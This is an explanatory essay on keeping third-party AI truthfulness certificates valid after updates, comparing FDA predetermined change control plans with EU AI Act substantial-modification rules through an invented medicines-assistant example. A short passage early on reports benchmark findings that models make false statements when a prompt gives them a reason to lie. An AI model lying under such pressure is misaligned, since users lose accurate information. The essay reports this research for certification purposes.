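# Pre-agreed change plans and substantial-modification thresholds for AI truthfulness certificates

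## What a truthfulness certificate claims and why an update puts it in doubt

A truthfulness certificate is a third party's dated statement that a particular AI system gave false answers no more often than a stated limit when answering questions in a particular subject area. No general official certificate of this kind exists. The EU AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy from systems it classes as high-risk, and auditors already certify how companies manage their AI, but neither involves certifying how often a system gives false answers.

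The first update would put such a certificate in doubt, because the certifier has tested only the system as it stood on one day. Developers replace models, rewrite instructions, add documents and adjust settings. Repeating the whole evaluation after every change is expensive, but if nobody reviews the changes, the certificate soon describes a system that no longer exists.

Two legal mechanisms address the same problem for other products. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, lets the maker of an AI device submit a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), a list of future changes that the maker may then carry out without a new submission. Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new legal assessment after a substantial modification, which is an unplanned change that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A pre-agreed set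 of updates, each with its own test, might also keep a truthfulness certificate valid, but that depends first on what the certificate claims.

### Truthfulness, honesty, faithfulness and calibration

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, drew the distinction on which such a certificate rests. They call a system truthful if what it states is true, and honest if it states only what it believes. For every statement S:

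- truthful: if the system states S, then S is true
- honest: if the system states S, then it believes S
- undeluded: if the system believes S, then S is true

An honest system with no false beliefs is also truthful, but one with false beliefs will repeat them in good faith. No system is strictly truthful, so in practice "truthful" means that a system rarely makes false statements.

There are two reasons to certify truthfulness rather than honesty. First, a certifier can compare a statement with the facts without knowing what the system believes. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that researchers can sometimes determine from a model's internals what it assesses to be true, but that honesty has no operational definition when they can't. Second, if training rewards a convenient falsehood and also enforces honesty, a system can satisfy both demands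 by coming to believe the falsehood.

Accuracy and honesty also diverge when measured. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) questioned 30 models about the same facts twice, once neutrally to find out what each model took to be true, and once under a prompt that gave it a reason to lie. Across 27 models, more training compute correlated with more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) and with less honesty (−0.60). The models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are out of date. The design still matters for a certificate, because a truthfulness test with only neutral questions would miss the false statements that appear under pressure.

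Faithfulness means agreement with a source the system has been given. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the example of an article reporting that the FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and a summary claiming that the FDA rejected it. That summary is both unfaithful and false, but an answer can be faithful and still be false if its source is wrong. Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025), in *Contradictions in Context*, had five language models answer questions about medicines from research abstracts published between 1975 and 2025, then compared the answers with official Australian consumer leaflets. The answers were less accurate when closely similar abstracts contradicted each other. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DrugClaw and DrugAudit*, score an answer's correctness separately from its faithfulness to the cited record, on a test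 of 3,772 drug-information items.

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that nine in ten of the statements it makes with 90% confidence are true. Evans and colleagues show that calibration isn't enough. A system that attached 90% confidence to nine obvious truths and one clear falsehood would be perfectly calibrated, but it would still mislead anyone who relied on the falsehood.

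Evans and colleagues wanted minimum standards of truthfulness that could differ between domains and rise as the technology improved. They proposed counting "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that a contemporary AI system could have recognised as such. Certification bodies would evaluate a system before its release, and adjudication bodies would rule on disputed statements afterwards. A certificate that counts all false statements, negligent or not, is easier to administer but harsher on the developer, since even an answer based on a leaflet that the manufacturer corrected an hour earlier counts against the system.

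### What the certificate has to specify

The medicines assistant, an invented example, answers questions from the public about prescription medicines. It searches a document collection and passes the passages it finds to a language model, which writes the answer. A certifier tests it on 2,000 questions and finds a false statement in 80 of the answers, or 4.0%. The resulting certificate has seven parts, whose contents are also invented.

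| Part of the claim | Medicines assistant |
|---|---|
| Configuration | One version of the model at one numerical precision; one system prompt (the standing instructions to the model); one snapshot of the document collection; fixed tools, filters and sampling settings |
| Domain | Prescription medicines, questions from the public, in English |
| Question distribution | A random draw from the questions that users asked over three months |
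| Way of judging | Pharmacists check each answer against current official product information; one false statement makes the answer false |
| Bound | At most 5% of answers contain a false statement |
| Confidence level | 95%, one-sided |
| Date | 1 September 2026 |

Changing any one row produces a different claim. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how much the configuration matters. It scored the same models on questions answered from memory, with a search tool, and from a supplied document. Claude 4.5 Opus got 30.6% right from memory and 73.2% with search. The question sets differ, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of search, but a certificate that named only the model would leave out something important. A newer version can also score lower. With search, scores fell from 77.7% for GPT 5 to 62.4% for its successor, GPT 5.1, and on supplied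 documents they fell from 69.6% to 50.0%, with margins of error of only about two points. Some of that drop may come from settings rather than the model itself, and the leaderboard doesn't separate the two.

The evidence covers only the certificate's domain. If the operator opens the assistant to questions about veterinary medicines, or to questions in Spanish, the 2,000 tested answers are not direct evidence about the new use.

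The question distribution is less obvious and probably easier to get wrong. Javadi and colleagues built their test as a grid of 1,476 medicines by six standard questions (what the medicine is for, warnings before use, interactions, dosage, guidance during treatment, side effects). A certifier who sampled evenly from such a grid would give a rarely prescribed drug the same weight as a common one, although users ask about the common one more often. The mix of question types also matters. According to *Literature Asymmetry between Efficacy and Limits in Drug Knowledge and Language Models* (2026), retrieval fails far more often on contraindications (who must not take a drug) than on indications (what it treats). Suppose that 500 of the certifier's 2,000 questions concerned contraindications and produced 35 of the 80 false answers (a rate of 7%), while the other 1,500 produced the remaining 45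 (3%). If contraindications later grow from a quarter of users' questions to 60%, the overall rate rises to 5.4% and the claim becomes false, even though the system has not changed.

Scores on the leaderboard depend heavily on the judging rule. On questions about images, Cheng and colleagues count an answer as accurate only if it covers the essential facts and contradicts none. GPT-5 passed on 44.1% of questions by that rule, and on 64.7% when only contradictions counted. The ranking also changes, with Gemini 2.5 Pro ahead of GPT-5 on the combined rule but behind it on contradictions alone. Smaller conventions also affect how many answers count as false. The annotators for *HalluScore* (2026) passed an answer whose core was right even if some detail was inaccurate, which the medicines certificate would count as false. They also passed "I don't know". That seems fair, but an assistant that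 declines every question would then have a perfect record, so a certifier should publish the rate of refusals next to the rate of false answers. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) is stricter and counts a claim as a hallucination even if it merely cannot be verified.

The certificate should also state the unit in which falsehoods are counted. Evans and colleagues suggest counting them per claim, per word, per question or per conversation. If each of the 2,000 answers contained ten claims and each of the 80 false answers contained exactly one false claim, the rate per claim would be 0.4%, a tenth of the rate per answer. A developer could lower the rate per claim further by padding answers with obvious truths.

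A certifier also can't replace pharmacists with an automated judge without changing the claim. Cheng and colleagues compared their automated judge of contradictions with human raters and found that it caught 78% of the contradictory answers but also flagged about 18% of the answers without contradictions. A judge with the same error rates would flag roughly 20% of the medicines assistant's answers when the true figure was 4%. Those error rates come from image questions and may not apply to medicines, but a certifier would have to measure the judge's errors and correct for them before relying on a 5% limit.

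The date matters because facts change. If a regulator adds a warning to a drug's label in November, an answer that was true in September becomes false.

### How 80 false answers support a limit of 5%

The certifier saw 2,000 answers, not all the answers that the assistant will ever give, so 4.0% is an estimate. Another random draw of 2,000 questions might have turned up 71 false answers, or 88. The upper bound allows for this luck of the draw. It is the highest true rate that is still reasonably compatible with finding only 80. The usual approximation takes the observed rate and adds a margin that shrinks as the sample grows:

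0.04 + 1.645 × √(0.04 × 0.96 / 2,000) ≈ 0.047

The bound is therefore about 4.7% (4.8% by exact calculation), below 5%, so the assistant passes. If the true rate were exactly 5%, the test would find 100 false answers on average, and 80 or fewer in only about 2% of draws.

A 95% confidence level means that if the certifier repeated the whole procedure many times with fresh questions, about 95 in 100 of the resulting bounds would be at or above the true rate. The bound is one-sided because the certificate guards only against the system being worse than it looks.

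Small changes to these numbers would push the bound above the 5% limit. With 90 false answers instead of 80, it would be 5.3%. With 8 false answers in 200 questions, which is the same 4.0% error rate, it would exceed 6%. At 99% confidence, the original 80 false answers give a bound just above 5%. The limit also applies only to the average. It allows one answer in twenty to be false, whether the error is a misdated approval or a tenfold overdose, which is why Evans and colleagues wanted evaluators to search separately for the worst falsehoods a system can produce.

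### How the assessed system stops being the system in use

In *AI Impermanence*, Brecker, Lins and colleagues (2025) interviewed 26 engineers, auditors and researchers about why assessments of AI systems go out of date. They sort the causes into change by accident, through updates, and by design.

Accidental change is change that nobody intended, such as a hidden flaw in the data, a shift in the outside world or a different hardware set-up. This would happen to the medicines assistant if a newly approved drug prompted many unfamiliar questions, or if the hosting company moved the model to other chips. Brecker and colleagues cite the grocery service Instacart, whose system for suggesting replacements for out-of-stock items fell from 93% to 61% accuracy in March 2020 because the pandemic had changed how people shopped.

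Updates are occasional and deliberate, and consist of retraining, new components or newly added data. For the assistant, an update is a new model version, the monthly load of leaflets or a rewritten system prompt. The developer knows what will change and when, so it has time to test the update before release.

Change by design is continuous because the system keeps learning while in use. The assistant would change in this way if it stored users' corrections and used them in later answers. There may then be no stable version to certify.

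Brecker and colleagues conclude from this that an unchanged system is not enough to keep a certificate valid, and they advise against setting fixed validity periods without regard to the system. Their interviewees also reported that organisations often avoid retraining for fear of making a working system worse. Avoiding updates would serve the medicines assistant poorly, because a frozen document collection lacks every warning issued since the freeze. The assistant would keep answering faithfully from documents that were no longer true.

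### What a certifier can do after an update

The certifier can keep the certificate as it is, retest the system in part, or retest it in full.

Keeping the certificate after an update is right when the change cannot affect the system's answers, as with a new typeface on the web page. If the change alters the configuration, keeping the certificate amounts to guessing that it still holds.

A full retest restores the original level of assurance, but it requires 2,000 new questions and more of the pharmacists' time. If every update requires a full retest, including updates that correct errors, developers will probably update less often.

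A partial retest covers what the update could plausibly have affected. If the developer replaces the leaflets for 40 heart medicines, the certifier asks about those 40 and adds a smaller sample from the rest of the domain, in case something else has changed. This only works if the certifier can tell how far the effects of a change extend, and Brecker and colleagues' interviewees doubted that anyone can. In their experience, assessors very often had to examine the entire system again after a round of learning. This objection is serious, but it rests on professional judgement, not on a comparison of partial with full retests. The interviews also ended in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, and most of the examples concern forecasting, image recognition and similar systems. Evans and colleagues were a little more hopeful about minor updates, because users' conversations with the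 old version should resemble those the new version will face, which gives the certifier realistic questions from the start.

A developer who chooses among these responses case by case, after seeing the new version's results, will be tempted to call the change minor. A change plan sets the response for each class of update before anyone has seen how the update performs.

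## How the FDA authorises changes to AI medical devices in advance

Without a predetermined change control plan, the maker of an AI medical device would need a new FDA authorisation for many of the changes worth making.

The FDA authorises AI devices by three routes. Premarket approval requires the maker to give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. A 510(k) clearance requires the maker to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, known as the predicate. De Novo classification is for low- or moderate-risk devices that have no predicate.

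In each case the authorisation covers the device that the maker submitted. The FDA's guidance on change plans for AI devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), gives the thresholds for a new submission. A 510(k) device needs a new submission for any change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness, or for a major change to its intended use. A device with premarket approval needs one for almost any change that affects safety or effectiveness. The maker documents changes below these thresholds in its own records.

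Developers retrain a diagnostic model to change its results, so retraining easily crosses the thresholds. A company that retrains a hospital alarm on new recordings each year might need a separate submission for each version.

### From the 2019 proposal to the current guidance

In April 2019 the FDA published a discussion paper that proposed reviewing two documents along with an AI device. The "pre-specifications" would list what the maker intended to change, and the "algorithm change protocol" would explain how it would make and test those changes. The current plan has the same two parts under other names and adds a risk assessment.

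Congress gave change plans a basis in law on 29 December 2022, when it added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under this section, a maker needs no new 510(k) or supplementary application for a change that is consistent with a plan the FDA has approved or cleared. The FDA may require the plan to include labelling, performance requirements for the changes, and notification if the device stops working as intended. The section applies to all devices, with or without AI. Agency staff stressed in *Final Guidance* (2025), an FDA webinar on the new rules, that plans are optional. A maker can still submit each change separately.

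The FDA issued draft guidance for AI devices in April 2023 and the final version in December 2024. The FDA's notice of the final version lists clarifications on scope, labelling, public summaries, monitoring after release, and how to carry out a change under a plan. The guidance isn't binding, but section 515C and the rules on new submissions are.

The agency reissued the guidance under the same title, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), on 18 August 2025, according to the FDA's *Recent Final Medical Device Guidance Documents*. The changes seem to have been mostly political. The FDA Group, which publishes an industry newsletter, reported that the agency had removed references to Biden-era AI policy. These were probably the December 2024 text's citation of the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* and its definitions of AI and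 machine learning, which came from President Biden's 2023 executive order. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, a summary of the new version by two lawyers, Brown and Szewczyk (2025), describes the same mechanism, with a decision flowchart and example scenarios as before. The FDA had also announced that it would update the guidance's references to its quality-system rules once amended rules took effect on 2 February 2026.

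### The three parts of a plan

The December 2024 text divides a plan into a description of modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment.

The description of modifications lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance the changed device should reach. The maker also states how often it expects to update the device, and whether software will install the change automatically or a person will decide each time. A change may be global, with every device receiving the same update, or local, with versions that differ between hospitals or patients. The maker has to explain what local conditions justify a local change.

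The modification protocol sets out how the maker will develop, test and release each change. Its four elements are data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures.

Data management covers the collection, quality and use of new data. The maker states which patients it will include, from how many sites, and how it will ensure that they represent the people doctors will use the device on. It also names the reference standard, which is the best available way of establishing each patient's true condition. For an X-ray, this might be the agreed verdict of several radiologists. Developers must have no access to the test data while they work on the model. If the maker plans to reuse test data for several updates, the FDA asks what will stop the developers from gradually learning what the data contain.

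In the retraining section of the plan, the maker identifies which parts of the software may change and what will trigger retraining, such as a certain quantity of new data, a fixed interval or signs that incoming data have drifted. If the maker intends to alter the model's structure, for example by adding layers to a neural network, it has to justify that too.

For the performance evaluation, the maker sets the study design, measures, statistical tests and pass marks before the new version exists. The tests cover both what the change is supposed to improve and anything it might damage. A retrained detector could find more tumours by flagging more patients, including healthy ones, so the FDA asks how the maker will check that a gain in sensitivity (the share of true cases detected) doesn't come with too large a loss of specificity (the share of healthy cases correctly left alone). The maker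 compares each new version with the last one, and also with the original device so that small losses don't add up unnoticed.

The update procedures describe how the maker will get a new version to users, what it will tell them, how it will monitor the device afterwards and, where relevant, how it could restore the previous version.

Each planned change has to be traceable to the methods used for it under each of the four elements. The FDA suggests showing this in a table with one row per change. Two changes may share a data collection method but have different performance tests.

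In the impact assessment, the maker compares the device with and without each change, weighs the benefits and risks, and explains how the protocol controls the risks. The maker must also discuss how the changes affect one another and what happens if it makes all of them. This last requirement is demanding because three planned changes that the maker can adopt in any combination allow eight versions of the device, counting the original, and ten allow 1,024.

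### Which changes are eligible

The FDA names three types of change that may suit a plan for an AI device:

- better measured performance, through retraining on new data of the same kind from the same intended population
- new inputs or compatible equipment, such as another make of scanner, or a limited addition like the patient's age
- certain changes in use and performance, such as adapting the device to a subgroup of its original patients once enough data on them exist

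All changes in a plan should maintain or improve the device's safety or effectiveness. A change that suits the plan for one device may be too risky for another, and some changes don't belong in any plan.

The FDA recommends that a plan contain a limited number of specific, testable changes. Its stated reason for the limit is an efficient review, but advance authorisation would require much the same limit anyway, because the FDA has to conclude that the device will meet the legal standard with every listed change before the changed versions exist. It can conclude that for "retrain on more recordings from the same type of sensor, with sensitivity no more than two points below the original", but could hardly do so for "improve the model as new techniques become available", because nobody could say in advance what to test. A maker that wants a broader set of changes can sometimes support it with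 more comprehensive testing.

The FDA allows automatic updates in principle, including those of a device that learns continuously. It regards them as more complex and suggests that makers set limits on how far such a device may change by itself.

Section 515C requires a device's intended use to stay the same, and a 510(k) device must also remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. The narrower "indications for use", which specify the condition and the patients, should generally stay fixed too, because the FDA considers most changes to them too difficult to assess in advance. It makes an exception for some small changes, such as naming an additional device that the product works with. The original evidence came from particular patients, users and decisions, so a new use may bring risks that the tests didn't cover. One of the guidance's examples is software that helps primary care providers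 assess skin lesions. If the maker offered it directly to patients, the image analysis could stay the same, but a patient might wrongly take a reassuring result as a reason not to see a doctor.

### One device from plan to release

The guidance gives six hypothetical examples. In one, software in an intensive care unit analyses heart rhythm, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The maker wants to retrain the model to reduce false alarms. Under its plan, the false-alarm rate must fall significantly, and sensitivity must not fall below the original device's by more than a set amount, called the non-inferiority margin.

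The FDA leaves the numbers blank, so suppose that the original device detects 90% of episodes and raises ten false alarms per patient per day, and that the margin is two percentage points. The maker collects new recordings as the protocol prescribes, retrains the model and tests it on recordings the developers have never seen. False alarms fall to seven a day. The new version detects 89.8% of episodes and, allowing for chance, its true sensitivity could be as low as 88.9%. That is still above 88%, the lowest the margin allows, so the update passes. If the test had shown 88.5%, with a lower bound of 87.5%, the update would have failed, even though the observed loss of 1.5 points is smaller than the margin.

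When a new version passes its tests, the maker updates the labelling with the new performance figures, informs users, records the change in its quality system and releases the version without making a new submission to the FDA.

In the variant that falls outside the plan, the maker retrains the model and finds that its false-alarm rate and sensitivity are unchanged, but that it can now also predict instability before it begins. The maker wants to advertise this ability, but the plan does not include such a change, and its methods and statistics were designed to detect existing instability, not to predict it. The maker therefore needs a new submission, even though the device appears to have become more useful.

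The other five examples draw the line in similar places.

| Device | Change within the plan | Change outside the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesion software | Use on further smartphones whose cameras meet a set minimum | Images from a thermographic camera; a version for patients |
| Ventilator settings software | Retraining for patients with one condition, hospital by hospital | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard |
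| Shoulder ultrasound assistant | Better sensitivity and specificity for abnormalities | A new claim of better performance in some of the children it covers |
| Feeding tube X-ray software | Higher sensitivity; use with further X-ray machines | Detection of a collapsed lung |
| Cancer imaging system used with a drug | Faster detection, with accuracy above a set floor | Patients outside the intended population; a new dosing regimen for the drug |

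The plan doesn't list most of the changes in the right-hand column, but they weren't excluded for poor performance. The collapsed-lung detector, for example, has the same sensitivity and specificity as the feeding tube model. The plan did list the ventilator change, but the maker couldn't apply the reference standard it had promised, and using a different one was enough to require a new submission.

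### When a change fails its test or departs from the plan

If an update misses its pass mark and the maker can't resolve the failure, the maker must record the failure and leave the change out. The maker may test again if an investigation shows that the cause was unrelated to the plan. Retesting is sensible when, for example, a faulty cable corrupted the test recordings. But this exception is also the weakest part of the procedure, because the maker conducts the investigation and the guidance doesn't limit the number of repeat tests. A maker that found an outside cause for every failure could keep retesting until the update passed by luck.

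If a maker releases a change without following the plan, it has to assess the change under the ordinary rules. The change will very likely need a new submission, because a plan contains only changes that would normally need one. A device that deviates from its plan is generally "adulterated" and "misbranded" in law, which makes it illegal to sell across state lines, and the FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction. The maker may decide not to make a planned change, or may submit it to the FDA in the ordinary way.

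The maker can't change the plan by itself. Adding a new pass mark or type of update generally requires a new submission, because changing the plan changes what the maker may later do to the device. The FDA focuses its review on what is new. It doesn't intend to re-examine changes the maker properly made under the old plan, but it does want a summary of them so that it knows the device's current state. If the FDA and the maker can't agree on a plan, the maker can withdraw it and still get the device authorised.

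When another company uses a device with a plan as its predicate, section 515C also requires it to compare its product with the version the FDA originally authorised, before any changes under the plan. A changed version can serve as a predicate only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission. Otherwise, a version the agency had never reviewed could become the standard for the next product.

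### What users learn about the changes

The FDA recommends that makers state on the label that the device uses machine learning, that it has an authorised plan, and that updates may change its performance, inputs or use. After an update, the label should describe the change, the data supporting it and the device's current performance. It shouldn't mention planned changes the maker hasn't made yet, because users might think the device already includes them.

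The public summary of the authorisation should describe the planned changes, the test methods and the performance an update must reach, though the maker may withhold trade secrets. Outsiders can therefore learn before the first update what the maker promised.

The FDA leaves some questions for the maker to consider, including whether users may refuse an update. Another is whether the maker will run old patient data through the new version and tell patients and users if the result differs in a way that matters for treatment. For someone whose earlier scan came back clear, this recheck could be more important than a change in average accuracy.

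### How much makers use the plans

Few AI devices seem to use such a plan, though the evidence is weak. IntuitionLabs' *FDA PCCP Guide for AI ML Software as a Medical Device*, a vendor's paper, cites expert opinion that most AI devices still run fixed models and only a small fraction use plans, but it doesn't give a number.

The evidence on updates in general is better. *Regulating AI Adaptation* (Wu et al., 2024) analysed how often, and in what ways, makers had updated AI devices authorised by the FDA. Makers reported retraining fewer than 2% of the devices on new data, but reported new functions or marketing claims for nearly a quarter. The retraining figure could be too low, since it counts only what makers reported. The cost of a new submission, which the plans are supposed to reduce, may also have discouraged some retraining. The figure for new functions and claims is more of a problem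 for the FDA's approach, because these were the most common updates in the study and are the hardest to include in a plan.

Wu and colleagues also tested models that detect collapsed lungs on X-rays. On data from new sites, performance fell by up to 0.18 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Retraining on a site's own data raised performance there by up to 0.23, but made the models significantly worse at their original site. An update can therefore improve a model at one hospital and worsen it at another, and a single average would hide the difference.

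It isn't clear whether the FDA has authorised a plan for any device built on a large language model. In the January 2025 webinar, FDA staff confirmed that the guidance applies to generative AI, but said it has no recommendations specific to that technology and advised makers to discuss their plans with the agency first. A plan must also belong to an authorised device, so a chatbot that the FDA doesn't regulate as a medical device can't have one.

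In the webinar, the staff also discussed whether a plan could cover adding AI to software that had none. They didn't rule this out, but one panellist thought it would be problematic because the studies behind the original software might be very different from those an AI version needed. The same problem would arise if the developer of a truthfulness-certified system replaced a fixed database lookup with a language model.

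### Monitoring, and differences between hospitals

In 2025, critics of adaptive medical AI objected that the 2019 proposal contained little about monitoring. They also warned that these devices' performance would vary over time and between sites. Two patients with the same condition might then receive different standards of diagnosis because one came in before an update or went to another hospital.

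The later guidance partly addresses the point about monitoring. It says the maker's plan should describe how the maker will monitor the device's safety and performance after release, and it lists questions about tracking harm by version, detecting declining performance in particular groups of patients, and reversing a bad update. But it also asks makers without a risk-based monitoring plan to explain why they don't need one, so a maker could in principle argue that it should be exempt. In January 2025 the FDA published a separate draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, on managing AI devices throughout their life.

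The guidance does less about variation. It permits local versions if the maker justifies them and the labelling covers site-specific changes. Users can then find out that their version differs, but labelling doesn't remove the difference. Banning local versions wouldn't produce equal treatment either, because the collapsed-lung models performed unequally across hospitals before anyone had adapted them. It matters more that each hospital's version meets an acceptable minimum, which the maker can check only by testing at each site or for each relevant group.

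### Why advance authorisation is feasible for these devices

The devices in the guidance's examples have narrow tasks. The feeding tube software looks for misplaced tubes on chest X-rays. A few measurements cover most of what could go wrong with it, and the maker can repeat them all after every update.

The maker can also measure the device against a reference standard. The standard may be imperfect, and the FDA asks how the maker will deal with disagreement between clinicians and mistakes in the standard. But once someone has checked whether the tube in an old X-ray was in the right place, the answer is settled and doesn't change when the maker releases new software.

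Because the intended use is fixed, the patients, the users and the decision stay broadly the same across versions. Test results from one version therefore remain relevant to the next, and the maker can compare versions on the same kind of cases.

The medicines assistant has a much wider task, since its users can ask about thousands of drugs in any words they like. Its reference standard also changes. Its operator can declare a fixed use, but people will still ask whatever they want.

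## When a change counts as a substantial modification under the EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, whether a changed system needs a new assessment depends partly on whether the change was planned. The EU has no separate application for a change plan.

The test applies only to high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses in eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. Annex I lists product safety laws, such as those for medical devices. A system is also high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party assessment. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider (usually the company that develops it) must complete a conformity assessment, which shows that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those for risk management, human oversight and accuracy.

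The medicines assistant probably isn't high-risk, because Annex III doesn't cover general questions about medicines. A certifier would therefore be using the Act's concept of substantial modification for a system the rule doesn't cover. The assistant could become high-risk if the operator marketed it as a medical device.

### The definition, clause by clause

Article 3(23) contains the definition, which appears in Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission*, a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. A change is a substantial modification if:

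- it happens after the system has gone on the market or into service
- the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment
- it either affects the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alters the intended purpose that the provider had assessed

The timing is usually clear, but trials with real users are a borderline case. Daniel Schnurr, a professor of information systems, discusses them in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank. A provider might send some users' requests to a new version to compare it with the old one. A regulator could regard this as research on the new version or as the release of a modified system. The paper discloses support or input from CERRE members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. Schnurr alone is responsible for its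 conclusions, but companies like these would face fewer new assessments if regulators set the threshold high.

A change counts as foreseen or planned only if it appears in the initial conformity assessment, so an internal product roadmap isn't enough. The definition doesn't settle how specific the plan must be. A provider that wrote "we will replace the language model when better ones appear" would have foreseen the replacement in some sense, but wouldn't have assessed it.

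"Affects compliance" is harder to interpret. A sensible test is whether the old assessment still proves that the system complies. Limiting the phrase to changes that make a system break the rules would add little, because a provider may not keep such a version on the market anyway. Schnurr suggests looking for new functions that bring new or greater risks, and for significant changes in performance, bias, robustness or interpretability. He would have regulators consider changes to the model, system prompts, tools, data sources, filters and human oversight. A rewritten system prompt could therefore be a substantial modification even if the model is unchanged.

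Recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, help in interpreting its articles but can't override them. Recital 128, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, is stricter than the article's definition because it calls for a new assessment after any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a change of operating system or software architecture. Under the article, a provider could test the new version and conclude that compliance was unaffected, whereas under the recital a possible effect would be enough to require a new assessment. Even under the article, the provider doesn't avoid much work, because it often can't classify an update until it has run some of the tests that a new assessment would require.

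The intended purpose is the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, technical documentation and sales materials, including the context and conditions of use. Advertising alone can therefore change the intended purpose, even if the software stays the same. This would happen if the medicines assistant's operator began promoting it to nurses for calculating doses.

Under Article 25, a company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. The same happens to a company that puts its own name on such a system or turns an ordinary system to a high-risk use. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) gives the example of an organisation that creates an agent to sift CVs. The original provider must then help the new one, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into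 a high-risk one. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, specifies that this help includes technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing.

A general-purpose chatbot usually has not had a conformity assessment, so there is no assessed version to compare an update with. A truthfulness certificate would provide that baseline.

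### Planned changes to a system that keeps learning

Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn in use, a change to the system or its performance doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider had already determined it at the time of the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

Point 2(f) of Annex IV requires the provider to document the predetermined changes in detail, along with the technical solutions that will keep the system compliant.

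Suppose the medicines assistant were a high-risk system that stored pharmacists' corrections and used them in later answers. Its provider might state which corrections the system accepts, which parts of the system they can alter, and how high the rate of false answers may rise. The technical solution could be a nightly test that restores the previous day's version if the rate exceeds that level. The provider wouldn't have to predict each correction, but it would have to show in the initial assessment that the system stays compliant anywhere within the permitted range. Schnurr notes that changes beyond the limits in the risk assessment could create new risks, and the exception wouldn't cover them.

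### Whether planned releases are exempt too

In many updates, a developer trains or buys a new model, tests it and releases it. Recital 128 describes learning as automatic adaptation, which doesn't fit these updates, so any exemption for a planned release must have another legal basis.

The best basis for pre-agreed change plans is the phrase "not foreseen or planned" in Article 3(23)'s definition of a substantial modification, which applies to every high-risk system, whether or not it learns. A change that the provider planned in the initial assessment falls outside this definition, and Article 43(4) requires a new assessment only for changes within it. Other provisions are consistent with this reading. The documentation required by Annex IV includes a description of predetermined changes, without limiting it to learning systems, and Article 13(3)(c) requires the same information in the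 instructions for use.

There are two objections to treating every planned change as already exempt. The exception for learning systems would then seem unnecessary. Also, under Recital 128, a change that may affect compliance should lead to a new assessment, and only predetermined changes to learning systems are exempt.

I don't think either is decisive.

The exception still serves a purpose, because the provider of a learning system can't foresee each change, only the range within which changes will fall, and that is clearly enough under Article 43(4). The recital can't narrow the definition in the article. Schnurr also treats planned releases as exempt. In one of his examples, a provider recalibrates a hospital system under a change plan declared in advance, and he considers the update unlikely to be a substantial modification when judged by itself.

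Under the wording of Article 3(23), a provider's planned release is probably exempt from a new assessment. No court has tested this reading, because the high-risk rules don't apply yet. A careful provider would describe planned releases in as much detail as Annex IV demands. The exemption covers only the new assessment, so releasing a planned update is still unlawful if it makes the system too inaccurate to meet the Act's requirements.

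### How far a declared accuracy figure supports a truthfulness claim

Article 15 requires a high-risk system to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout its life. The provider must declare the accuracy level and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use.

For some systems, the declared accuracy metric has little to do with truthfulness. A recruitment tool's accuracy, for example, might be the share of its shortlisted candidates whom experienced recruiters would also have chosen. But for a system that answers questions, the provider could declare the percentage of answers that contain a false statement. If the declaration also specified everything else that a truthfulness certificate does, it would make the same claim as the certificate.

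But Article 15 doesn't oblige the provider to choose that metric. The provider could instead declare a score on a multiple-choice pharmacy exam, which might be correct and still reveal little about the answers the system writes for patients. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing technical standards for the Act that may eventually narrow the choice, and a provider that follows the finished versions will be presumed to comply. According to Data Protection Report, three of these standards, on risk management, cybersecurity and quality management, were out for public comment in May 2026. Most of the others were still in preparation.

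The declaration also comes from the provider, whereas a certificate comes from a third party. But a provider of a high-risk system could declare the certified limit as its accuracy metric, and would then have a legal duty to keep that figure correct after the certifier's work ended.

The form of the declaration affects how the provider must treat updates. Suppose the provider declares a false-answer rate of 4.0%, and a test of the next version finds 82 false answers in 2,000, or 4.1%. The declared figure is now slightly out of date. If the provider had instead declared a limit of 5%, the declaration would still hold, because the upper bound on the rate is also below 5%. A declared limit leaves room for small changes, but it is useful only if it is strict enough to matter to users.

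### What a new assessment has to repeat

Recital 128 bases substantial modification on an established idea in EU product law. The European Commission set it out in the *Blue Guide*, its handbook on product rules, most recently in 2022. As CERRE's paper summarises the guide, a modified product counts as new when:

- its original performance, purpose or type has changed in a way that the initial risk assessment did not foresee
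- the nature of the hazard has changed or the level of risk has risen
- someone makes the product available or puts it into service

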